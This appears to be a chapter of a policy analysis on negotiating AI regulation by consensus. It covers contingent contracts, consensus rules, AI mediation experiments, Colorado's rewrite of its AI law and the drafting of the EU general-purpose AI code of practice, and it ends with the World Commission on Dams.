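Parties that disagree about the future can sometimes use that disagreement to reach a *contingent agreement*, in which a commitment takes effect only if a stated event or measurement occurs. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* suggests that each party describe the future it expects, and that the parties then negotiate terms for each of those futures and put both sets in the contract.

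Suppose the coalition wants one more duty. The developer would lose 50 from it and the coalition would gain 40. Adding it outright would take the developer from 70 to 20, and the developer would refuse. So the draft applies the duty only if a model crosses a defined capability threshold. The developer thinks this has a 10% chance of happening, so it expects to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5. The coalition puts the chance at 60%, so it expects to gain 0.6 × 40 = 24. By their own estimates, the developer now stands at 65 and the coalition at 84.

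The clause works only because they disagree. If both put the chance at 60%, the developer would expect to lose 30, end up at 40, and do better with no deal. For the same reason the offer tests sincerity. A developer that tells legislators such models are far off, and privately expects one next year, will find a reason to reject a clause that should cost it almost nothing. (A sincere developer might also refuse, if it is risk-averse and could not survive the duty.)

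Delegates may overlook these bets. *It's a Bet!*, an article in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, argues that negotiators are most likely to build contingent agreements when they thoroughly explore how to use their differences. It predicts that this is less likely when their concern for the relationship and their accountability to others are out of balance. Commission members answer to boards and memberships and may barely know each other, so the facilitator should probably raise contingent terms rather than wait for them to do so.

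### Who measures the threshold

Under the bet, the developer and the coalition no longer have to agree on whether dangerous capabilities are coming, but they will eventually have to agree on whether a test shows that those capabilities have arrived. The stakes will be higher then. If the threshold is crossed, the developer drops to 20, well below what it expected without a deal, so it has a strong incentive to dispute the test result.

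The argument can come down to a very small difference, as it did when METR calculated 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of two. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, while METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If a duty costing 50 had been tied to this threshold, the whole cost would have depended on a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

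This can happen without bad faith. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. The choice of measurement tool also matters. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the company's argument overlooked a possible large speed-up before AI fully automated the research. A contract with a threshold at "full automation" could therefore miss the change that worried the coalition.

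The parties can deal with some of this in the text of the agreement. They can name the measurer, the test and the dates before anyone knows the result, and provide that the duty applies if the developer withholds the data. They can also phase the duty in instead of applying it all at once. If it rose steadily as the measured speed-up went from 1.5 to 2.5, the developer would bear a cost of 23.5 at 1.97 and 25 at 2.0, a difference hardly worth a lawsuit. The developer might still hold a model just under the line, and the parties can't easily prevent this because the developer decides when to train and test its models.

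### What counts as consensus

Members have to choose their test for consensus before they know who will be in the minority. In US negotiated rulemaking, consensus means unanimity among the interests on the committee by default, but the U.S. Code lets a committee agree on a different definition. The guide advises groups to seek unanimity but settle for overwhelming support, and suggests that less than 90% in favor could hardly be called consensus. A 90% threshold allows one dissenter on a committee of 12 to 15 and two on a committee of 25.

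| Rule | Hold-out power | Vagueness | Legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | High, since any member can name a price for consent | High, since blurring a clause may be the only way to keep everyone | Strongest, because nobody was outvoted |
| Unanimity minus one | Lower, since two members must hold out together | Somewhat lower | Strong, unless the dissenter speaks for those who bear the cost |
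| Supermajority with written dissent | Low | Lowest, since objections can go in the dissent | Depends on who dissents |

Under the looser rules, a head count can overstate how broad support is. A proposal could have the support of 23 of 25 members even though the only two union representatives oppose it. A commission could also require a majority within each caucus.

Two Education Department cases show that the value of a veto depends on what happens after someone uses it. In the 2025 talks on Public Service Loan Forgiveness, the department wanted to exclude employers with a "substantial illegal purpose". The proposal covered conduct that could affect organizations serving undocumented immigrants and transgender people. One negotiator opposed the final text. *Negotiated Rulemaking on Public Service Loan Forgiveness Fails to Reach Consensus*, from NAICU, an association of private colleges,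 explains that this vote let the department publish its own language, though it was likely to keep the changes it had already made.

Czulada (2025), writing for the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, called the talks "lose-lose" for borrowers. Consenting would have meant endorsing a rule she considered illegal, while the lone dissenter's refusal blocked consensus but left the department free to write the rule it wanted. Refusing did have some value, because the department's procedures bar negotiators who reach consensus, and the groups they represent, from criticizing the text in the public comments.

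In January 2026 another U.S. Department of Education committee reached consensus on holding college programs accountable for their results, after many observers had given up on it. Nearly everyone voted thumbs up. The member for legal assistance groups representing student borrowers abstained, according to Community College Daily's *Washington Watch* (2026), which preserved consensus because only active dissent blocks it. Members can abstain to show that they dislike a text but dislike the alternative more. The department's protocols for another committee also ask members not to block consensus without serious reservations, although nobody can check how serious a reservation is.

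Members who can't agree should put their reasons in writing. Under the U.S. Code, a committee that fails to reach consensus may still report the areas where it agreed, and any member may attach an addendum. A useful dissent identifies the clause, the reason for opposing it and the change that would have won the member's support. If dissent is too easy, members may write objections instead of making concessions. The facilitator can reduce this risk by accepting dissents only after the group has tried one last time to resolve them.

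### The lowest common denominator

Critics of consensus argue that it produces weak agreements, because any member can strike out what it dislikes. The facial-recognition guidelines of 2016, which let each company decide how to apply them, read like such an agreement, even though the most critical participants had already left. If the parties in the invented dispute voted clause by clause, the developer would strike out both audits and publication, and the coalition would reject a text without them. Both might sign a sentence calling for "appropriate transparency", but it would have no effect.

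Splitting the difference is a milder version of the problem. In November 2025, an Education Department negotiator defended a disputed definition of a professional student as imperfect but "a perfect definition for the purposes of consensus", according to a transcript from the U.S. Department of Education (2025). The negotiator's reason was that the two sides had started far apart and "met in the middle". The midpoint between two opening demands depends on how extreme they were, and may be a poor policy.

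Defenders of consensus answer that the objection assumes members decide each issue separately. In the package above, the coalition gets full audits, which is more than it would get at the midpoint and as much as it would get under the strict law. The developer agrees because it gains on publication. The department's negotiator listed several other concessions in the same speech, including more choices for borrowers in default, and could make a similar case.

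This is a good reply where members rank the issues differently, but it is much weaker if one issue matters more to everyone than all the rest, as a ban on building more capable models might. Members may also find it easiest to agree on terms that burden groups without a seat, such as small developers who would have to pay for the same audits. And if the strict law is unlikely to pass, the coalition will settle for very little, so the text will probably be weak whichever rule the group adopted.

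### Taking the draft home

Before the final decision, members take the next-to-last draft to their organizations, early enough for feedback to change it. Under the guide, each representative then signs in their own name, even if their organization can't commit as a whole, and the signature is a promise to help carry out the agreement. A personal promise is not enough for a commission that wants companies to open their records, so the ground rules should record which representatives can bind their organizations. An attorney general can usually sign for the office, while a trade association may need its board's approval and a union may have to poll its members.

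The Public Policy Research Institute and the Consensus Building Institute warn representatives to explain the talks to their own organizations throughout. A member who sees only the opening demand and the final text will notice what the representative gave up, but may not know what the other side gave in return. Part of the organization may then break away and try to block the agreement. The facilitator can ask early which members are likely to do this and work their concerns into the draft.

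An organization may also approve the draft on condition that something changes. If the change is small and the others accept it, this avoids another full round. But a delegate can cite a stubborn board, real or invented, to extract a last concession from people who have already committed. One remedy is to set one deadline for every organization's answer and open the answers together.

### AI mediators

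Redrafting takes up much of a facilitator's time, and language models are good at drafting. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote a batch of possible group statements (32, for example). A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements, and the system combined the predictions as in a ranked-choice election. Participants ranked statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised versions, the group ranked them,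 and everyone chose between the original winner and the revised winner. Each question took about 15 minutes.

More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The revised statements won more approval than the first ones, and groups ended up less divided than when they started. The team replicated the findings with a demographically representative UK sample. It also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most.

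Fifty-six percent is a modest lead. The machine's bigger advantage is speed, since it needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, fairness and scale than on outperforming human mediators. The 2024 system used a much weaker language model than those available now, so a new version would presumably write better. But the experiments tested only one part of a mediator's job. They left out gathering the opinions and managing the conversation, and no participant had to trade one issue against another.

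Critics have objected to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus its purpose. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and counting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. For example, an earlier system could either weigh everyone's approval equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person's. Choosing between these is close to choosing between majority rule and unanimity, so the members of a commission should make that choice themselves, in the ground rules.

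The evidence on minorities is mixed. The Habermas Machine at first represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, then gave minority opinions extra weight after the round of criticism. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views, and want such systems kept at a distance from formal decisions. A facilitator who uses such a system should check each summary with the smallest caucus first.

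Later work lets AI agents speak for people who are absent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public platform where each user's agent interviews the user, remembers the answers, and then joins deliberations on its own. The platform had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same words. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive.

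An agent that does not retain what is particular about a union would represent that union poorly. Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with AI models as judges. They found that no method was best both at representing the agents' views and at giving a policymaker something to draft from. This looks a lot like the lowest-common-denominator problem, but in statements drafted by software.

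Results with individual citizens may not carry over to organizations. A citizen in the experiment could endorse a statement because it seemed fair, but a delegate has a mandate and must consider whether the text is better than no agreement. Even if she changes her mind, her organization may still disagree. A machine that looks for the most agreeable wording might well propose half the audits and half the publication, which sounds balanced but leaves both sides where they would be without a deal.

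Delegates also have more reason to mislead the system. Tessler and colleagues chose to combine rankings partly because rankings leave people less to gain from exaggerating how strongly they feel. But the system predicts those rankings from what people write, so a developer's lawyers could shift the draft in the company's favor by overstating how strongly it opposes audits. A human facilitator who had interviewed the company might notice the exaggeration.

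To find a good package, an AI mediator would need the confidential priorities that members tell a facilitator, and few attorneys general would type theirs into a model owned by a company they may sue. Google, whose researchers built the Habermas Machine, is itself a frontier developer. A commission could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers and let the facilitator use it to suggest wordings and look for trades. The commission could first test the model on a finished negotiation by giving former delegates the model's draft and asking whether their organizations would have ratified it.

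## Colorado's AI working group and the EU code of practice

The opposing sides never signed the same text in the facial-recognition talks in Washington or the copyright talks in London. Two other AI negotiations produced texts that governments adopted. In Colorado, a small group met in private and agreed on a replacement for the state's AI law. In the European Union, 13 independent experts wrote a code of practice for companies that build large AI models. About a thousand participants commented on the code but did not have to agree to it.

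### Colorado's 2024 law and the failed attempts to revise it

In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It covered AI systems that help decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. It required *developers*, who make such systems, and *deployers*, who use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. An employer that buys software to score job applicants is a deployer. The law also required risk assessments, detailed disclosures and reports to the state attorney general.

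Polis had reservations about the law even as he signed it, and technology companies opposed it from the start. In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised in a public letter to revise it well before it took effect in February 2026. Phil Weiser, the attorney general, would have to enforce the law, and Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, was its main sponsor. The letter gave companies that disliked the law good reason to hold out for a version they preferred.

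The first attempt to revise the law began in August 2024, when a task force of 26 people, including lobbyists and four lawmakers, started meeting. The task force's report, published by the Colorado General Assembly, lists presentations from a law professor, a privacy think tank and companies such as Amazon and Salesforce, and records more disagreement than agreement. Rodriguez introduced a bill anyway, about ten days before the 2025 session ended, and killed it when few of the participants backed it. The legislature took up the law again in a six-day special session in August 2025. Two competing bills failed, and lawmakers could agree only to move the law's start date to June 30, 2026.

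Liability was the main obstacle in August. One bill would have made developers and deployers *jointly and severally* liable, so a victim of discrimination could collect the whole award from either of them. For example, if a rejected job applicant won $100,000 and the court found the software company 70% at fault and the employer 30%, she could collect all of it from the employer, who would then have to recover $70,000 from the software company. If each paid only its own share, she would have to collect from both, and would get only $30,000 if the software company had gone bankrupt. The rule therefore creates conflict between employers and the companies whose software they buy, as well as between businesses and consumers.

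### The governor's closed group

In October 2025 Polis tried again with a smaller group. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) counted 18 members from three blocs: AI developers, companies and agencies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025) counted 19, plus two nonvoting members. This time the group included no lawmakers or lobbyists, and only five of the task force's 26 members returned. The group met in private.

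The Colorado working group's members included Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado; Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, on the consumer side; Adam Burrows, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Range Ventures; and Roger Gose, who runs technology for a school district in Garfield County. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, also took part.

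In his letter to the group, Polis asked for policies that reduce bias but also help innovation and match national standards, and he warned that "Colorado should not go it alone". He could veto any bill that came out of the process, so the members probably read the letter as a guide to what he would sign.

It is less clear who ran the meetings. In August, the Colorado Chamber had proposed a similar group led by a mediator, and the Gazette reported before the first meeting that the group would employ a professional facilitator. Five months later, The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) named no facilitator. It credited Burrows and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project as go-betweens for the business and consumer groups. Neither was neutral, since Burrows's firm works with dozens of companies that the 2024 law would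 have affected and Gilman's organization spoke for consumers. Such a pair can work because each side trusts one of them, but neither has the job of speaking up for a party that both would find it convenient to leave out.

### The bargain

Burrows said the two sides needed hundreds of hours to deal with liability and enforcement. The published draft is labeled "Version: KILO", which suggests that it was the eleventh, since Kilo is the eleventh word in the radio alphabet.

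The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer buys software for scheduling shifts and uses it to choose whom to fire, only the employer is responsible for that use. The draft creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. It also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. This matters to small deployers because a large software company could otherwise use its standard contract to shift its share of the liability to them.

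Under the draft, developers give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, known limits and the kinds of data it was trained on. Deployers tell people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the system played and how to ask for more information.

The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human to reconsider. Companies and schools had feared that the 2024 law would overwhelm their staff with appeals. The draft requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the notice has to explain how to request one only "if available". Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* points out that this wording does not guarantee anyone a review. The draft is stricter about what counts as a review. The reviewer must be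 trained, look at the relevant evidence, have the power to overrule the system, and not simply defer to it.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The draft gives individuals no new right to sue over a missing notice or a refused review, although they can still sue for discrimination under older laws. A company that breaks the rules gets 90 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can seek penalties, unless it broke them knowingly or repeatedly.

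This looks like the kind of package facilitators try to build. Businesses got rid of the risk assessments and avoided private lawsuits. Consumer groups got notices, corrections, some access to human review, and liability for developers as well as the businesses that use their products. Schools could rely on the procedures they already follow under the federal student-privacy law, which mattered to Gose because small districts had no staff for anything more.

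The group won some consent more easily, through exemptions. Late in the talks, members were still arguing about whether to leave out hospitals and insurers altogether. Under the draft, insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms count as complying, at least for their insurance business. Most health-care providers need only give patients a general notice that they use such technology, though they have fuller duties when they use it for hiring or to decide who gets financial help. Hospitals were represented in the group. The draft requires less explanation for a decision about a patient's treatment than for one about an apartment, and patients might reasonably question that difference.

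### A unanimous vote with conditions

On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously. The argument had continued until the night before, when Furman was still suggesting another delay.

Although the vote was unanimous, *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* (Coltrain and Klamann, 2026) reported that nearly every member had also asked for "targeted revisions", and that one member's revisions might annoy another. Burrows was one of the few who accepted the draft as it stood. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that there were "many caveats" behind the yes votes. The group also had not planned how to get its text through the legislature, and Robinson called the next steps "clear as mud".

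The members still had good reasons to settle, because each side disliked what it expected without a deal. If the talks failed, the 2024 law, which businesses had fought for two years, would take effect on June 30. Furman had said she would support another postponement, but businesses could not count on one. Consumer groups had the stronger law on the books but could lose it. The legislature had already postponed it once, and the day before Polis's announcement the Washington Post reported that the Trump administration was working with House Republicans to block state AI laws. In the facial-recognition talks of 2014 and 2015, by contrast, companies did not face a strict law if they failed to agree.

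The consumer groups' position soon got worse. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement and that a federal court blocked it on April 27 while the case continued. A consumer group that had held out in March for something closer to the 2024 law would have been defending a law that nobody could enforce.

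### Senate Bill 26-189

Rodriguez, who had no seat in the group, had not yet read the draft when Polis announced it. He had once killed his own AI bill rather than let others change it. But in the last days of the session, he and the Senate president sponsored Senate Bill 26-189, which was very close to the group's text. Klamann reports in *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination* that the group's members asked legislators not to alter the main points, and that legislators mostly complied. The bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. "Everybody lost and everybody won", Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026). Polis signed the bill on May 14.

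One success isn't enough to establish that the second group reached agreement because it excluded lawmakers. Unlike the earlier task force, which included lawmakers and failed, it also had a closer deadline, a hostile federal government and many new members. Excluding lawmakers was risky because they could have rewritten the package afterwards, and a member that had made a concession might then have lost what it got in return. The members' joint lobbying probably helped to prevent this, since a legislator who wanted to change the liability clause would have had to oppose both the Chamber of Commerce and the ACLU.

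The legislature changed some details of the group's draft. It cut the time companies have to fix a violation from 90 days to 60, and it ended that grace period from January 1, 2030. The attorney general must also report every year, beginning in January 2028, on enforcement and on how often companies got time to fix a problem, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The statute requires the attorney general to write rules on corrections and human review, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), while the group's draft required only rules on notices after a bad decision. These changes mostly favor consumers, though several organizations had asked for more. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reports that the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, wanted no grace period.

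### What consumers lost

The biggest loss from the 2024 law is the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new law also drops the duties to run a risk-management program and assess a system's impact, and developers no longer have to tell the attorney general about known risks of discrimination. After an unfavorable decision, the 2024 law would have required a statement of the principal reasons, while the new law requires only a description of the decision and the system's role in it. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) notes that the group's draft also dropped decisions about legal services. The new law does not cover them either.

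The duties that the new law dropped were meant to find harm that notices and appeals can easily miss. Suppose an employer's software rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. The 2024 law would have required the employer to check for this. Under the new law, each rejected applicant gets a notice and can ask for a human review, but she sees only her own case, so she can't tell that the software also turned down most of the other applicants over 50. She can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law if she suspects discrimination strongly enough to hire a lawyer.

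The new law bans new private lawsuits, which Representative Javier Mabrey and others criticized. Consumer groups failed to gain a right to sue, but they had none to lose, since the 2024 law had also left enforcement to the attorney general. The new law may reach further in one respect. Davis Polk notes that a decision now needs only to "relate to" a person's access to a job, a home or another covered service, while the old law required a material effect. But a system must also materially influence the outcome, which Mayer Brown considers a higher bar than the old one.

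Whether consumer groups did well in the compromise depends on what would otherwise have happened to the 2024 law. They gave up a great deal if it would have taken effect as written, but if the court or Congress would have stopped it, they gained the notices and reviews while giving up almost nothing. Dennis Dougherty, who directs the Colorado AFL-CIO, told lawmakers that the bill "may be the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states. The court order makes his first claim fairly convincing.

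### The argument moves to the attorney general

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt the required rules before then. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) collected early comments until July 13 and filed draft rules on August 11. A revised draft followed on October 6, and a public hearing took place on October 26.

Business and consumer groups both asked for changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses should get at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection is fair, since Attorney General Weiser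 leaves office in January and his successor will enforce the rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups. The privacy organization EPIC, the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and the Consumer Federation of America, which had walked out of the facial-recognition talks in 2015, together asked for stronger rules.

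Part of this dispute comes from vague phrases that helped the working group's members agree in March. The law covers a system only if it "materially influences" a decision, and the group left it to the attorney general to clarify what that means. The draft rules presume material influence in some situations, and Crenshaw wants that presumption narrower. "Commercially reasonable" review is also vague. An employer with 10,000 applicants might think it reasonable to do no review, and a rejected applicant would disagree. Someone still has to decide what these phrases mean, and this time the parties can only comment.

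### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. The rules are broad. For example, companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable models, but the Act does not explain in detail how. It therefore provides for a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must still comply with the Act.

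The European Commission's AI Office, which also supervises these companies, organized the drafting. As the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes, nearly 1,000 participants joined an online opening session on September 30, 2024. They included AI companies, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. They divided into four working groups:

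1. Transparency and copyright.
2. Assessing systemic risk.
3. Technical measures to reduce systemic risk.
4. Company governance of systemic risk.

The AI Office chose the groups' chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical measures.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. Participants could speak in meetings or comment in writing, usually within two weeks of a meeting. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs read the submissions and decided what to change. There was no vote, and nobody could block a clause. Unlike a mediator with a single negotiating text, the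 chairs did not have to keep revising until the parties accepted the result.

### How discrimination dropped down the list

The treatment of discrimination shows how much this freedom mattered. The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies should assess, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks that companies might consider. Civil rights groups objected, but discrimination did not return to the main list. The final code names four risks that every company with a model in the top category must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they may still assess discrimination, but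 they have a good deal of say in whether they do.

The legal argument for the change is that the Act ties systemic risk to what the most capable models can do, and a much weaker model can discriminate just as well. The Act also has separate rules for AI in areas such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). So Colorado and the EU both ended up asking companies to do less to look for discrimination in advance. Colorado's consumer representatives accepted this as part of a deal, while the groups that objected in the EU got nothing in return because their consent wasn't needed.

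The chairs also disappointed people who wanted commitments that outsiders could measure. The second draft had attached performance indicators to many of its measures. The third draft dropped them in favor of stricter reporting, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version, which has none. The third draft had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with the most capable models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final code still has two for all providers, but only ten more for those with the most capable models. The chairs merged some commitments between drafts, so the lower count does not in itself mean the code is weaker.

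### Two complaints about access

Industry complained that it had too little influence. In a 2024 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, two lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that only about 40 of the 1,000 participants (4%) were companies that build general-purpose models. These companies would have to follow the code, and the lawyers argued that the Act gives them a larger role than everyone else. The lawyers also worried that other participants might "hijack" the process, that too many chairs were academics, and that ideas such as compulsory outside audits went beyond the Act.

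Civil society groups, by contrast, complained that the model companies had too much influence. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organizations that monitor lobbying, argued that the companies had enjoyed privileged access. The companies took part in the working groups like everyone else, but also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission's timetable supports the complaint. The first of these workshops took place in October 2024, and the Commission scheduled the fourth round for late March 2025. The chairs didn't announce plans for extra workshops with civil society and with businesses that build on the models until they released the third draft that March.

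Both complaints are accurate, but the one about access seems stronger. The 4% share would have mattered if the participants had voted. Since the chairs decided, each side's influence depended on how well it could explain itself to them, and the companies had more chances to do that. The workshops were reasonable in one respect, because only the companies know how they test their models and what a measure would cost them. A joint workshop with a few critics present would have given the chairs the same information and let the critics question it.

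Only the companies could refuse to sign the code. The two lawyers mentioned this power when they warned that an impractical code could remain "a piece of paper". It gave objections from a few large companies more weight than those from a civil rights group, which could make the chairs uncomfortable but could not leave the code with no one to follow it.

### Who signed, and what the code does now

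The chairs missed the Act's deadline of May 2, 2025, and the Commission published the code on July 10, about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

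Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. It mainly checks whether signatories are keeping their commitments. Signatories can still face penalties, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

These differences became more important on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies could use the code to prepare during its first year, and it is now used in enforcement.

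AI agents are already putting the code under strain. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code includes extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act contains little on either. They also worry that the EU relies too much on self-regulation, since companies have wide discretion in how they carry out their commitments. This drawback is roughly what one would expect from dropping the indicators.

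### The two processes compared

| | Colorado working group | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 18 or 19 voting members | About 1,000 participants |
| Openness | Closed meetings; the public saw the text at the end | Public drafts; meetings for registered participants; separate workshops for model companies |
| Who held the pen | The members, with two of them as go-betweens | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
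| Who had to agree | Every voting member | No participant; each company chose whether to sign |
| Deadline | June 30, 2026, after one postponement | May 2, 2025; the chairs finished about ten weeks late |
| Backstop | The 2024 law, until a court blocked it | The AI Act, which applies with or without the code |
| Result | A state law that binds companies whether or not they took part | A voluntary code that most large Western developers signed |

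The EU could admit a thousand participants because it did not need their consent, whereas Colorado needed every participant to agree. It is hard to see how even a hundred people could have bargained over the liability clause. Keeping the group small meant that many Coloradans had to trust somebody else to speak for them in meetings they could not watch.

Outsiders can trace changes to the EU's text more easily because they can compare the published drafts and see, for example, when discrimination moved to the second list. In Colorado, they can't tell who proposed the hospital exemption or what the hospitals' representatives offered for it. Privacy may well have helped the Colorado group, because Furman and Robinson could each consider a concession without the press reporting it. But the group could have published an interim draft, as the EU's chairs did three times, and still kept its conversations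 private.

Only in Colorado could the negotiators change the law that gave businesses a reason to negotiate. Participants in the EU process could influence how companies would show that they comply with the AI Act, but they could not weaken the Act itself, so it would still apply unchanged even if a civil society group lost every argument about the code. In Colorado, consumer groups gave up the stricter law to get an agreement. They may not get such good terms next time, because if the stronger bill that Mabrey has promised to bring in 2027 fails, businesses will face only the law they have already accepted.

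Agreement gave Colorado's text more defenders. Working group members who had argued for months lobbied together for the result, and it passed almost intact. The EU's participants had no duty to defend the code, and Meta could attack it within days of publication. But Colorado's members defended their package together only until the statute passed, and the same sides are now fighting over the rules.

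There is little evidence yet of how either text works in practice, because the Commission has been able to fine companies for only four months and Colorado's law has not taken effect. The attorney general's first report, in January 2028, should show how many violations the state found in a year and how often companies got 60 days to fix them. It may not show how many people the software wrongly turned down, because Colorado dropped the duty to check for that along with the 2024 law.

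## What became of agreements on dams, coal, forests and water

Colorado's AI law has not yet taken effect, so nobody knows whether the deal behind it will last. Older agreements on dams, coal, forests and water have had seven to 26 years to succeed or fail. In each case, people from opposing sides agreed on a long text, and governments then decided how much of it to use.

### The World Commission on Dams

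By 2000 the world had about 45,000 large dams. Their reservoirs had flooded villages and indigenous land, and during the 1990s campaigners in many countries fought to stop new dams. The World Bank, which lent money for dams, was a frequent target. It reviewed its record, but critics dismissed the review as partial and inadequate. The bank then worked with the World Conservation Union, a network of governments and conservation groups, to set up a more independent review, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000).

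After intense negotiations, a commission of 12 people started work in 1998. Kader Asmal, a South African government minister, chaired it. Its members included Medha Patkar, who led the protests against dams on India's Narmada River, and Göran Lindahl, who ran ABB, an engineering company that sold equipment to hydropower plants. Most of the others were engineers, academics, officials or people from nonprofits.

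The commissioners had to review how well large dams had worked and write standards for future ones. They spent much of the next two years gathering evidence. Researchers surveyed 125 dams, studied a few in depth and wrote 17 reviews of broader topics. Clarke (2000) explains in *Cross check survey* that the survey linked the detailed studies to global patterns. If one dam had cost far more than planned, the survey could show whether that was unusual. The commission also received 947 submissions and heard from 1,400 people at four regional consultations, by NS Energy's count. It published all this evidence on its website, which has since closed, but the research institute IIED keeps an archive.

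The final report came out in November 2000. According to edie's *Nelson Mandela and World Commission on Dams launch 'landmark' report*, the commissioners found that dams had brought large benefits, but that local people had too often suffered unacceptable and unnecessary harm. Dams had also tended to cost more and deliver less power and water than planned.

The recommendations in the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* cover five points at which someone decides whether a project goes ahead. Under the 26 guidelines, developers should, among other things, negotiate with the people a dam would displace and obtain the consent of indigenous communities before building. Patkar signed the report but argued in an added comment that the problem was the whole model of development, not only dams.

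The commission, which had no power over dam builders, then disbanded. India rejected the guidelines, as did China, which had nearly half of the world's large dams. The World Bank had helped create the commission but agreed only to treat the guidelines as a non-binding reference. Governments that borrowed from the bank feared that a consent requirement would let a small group veto a national project.

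*A Watershed in Global Governance?*, a study of how the commission worked, distinguishes narrow consensus from broad consensus. The 12 commissioners reached a narrow consensus among themselves, which was impressive given who they were. But Lindahl could not commit the hydropower industry to it, and no commissioner could commit the Chinese government.

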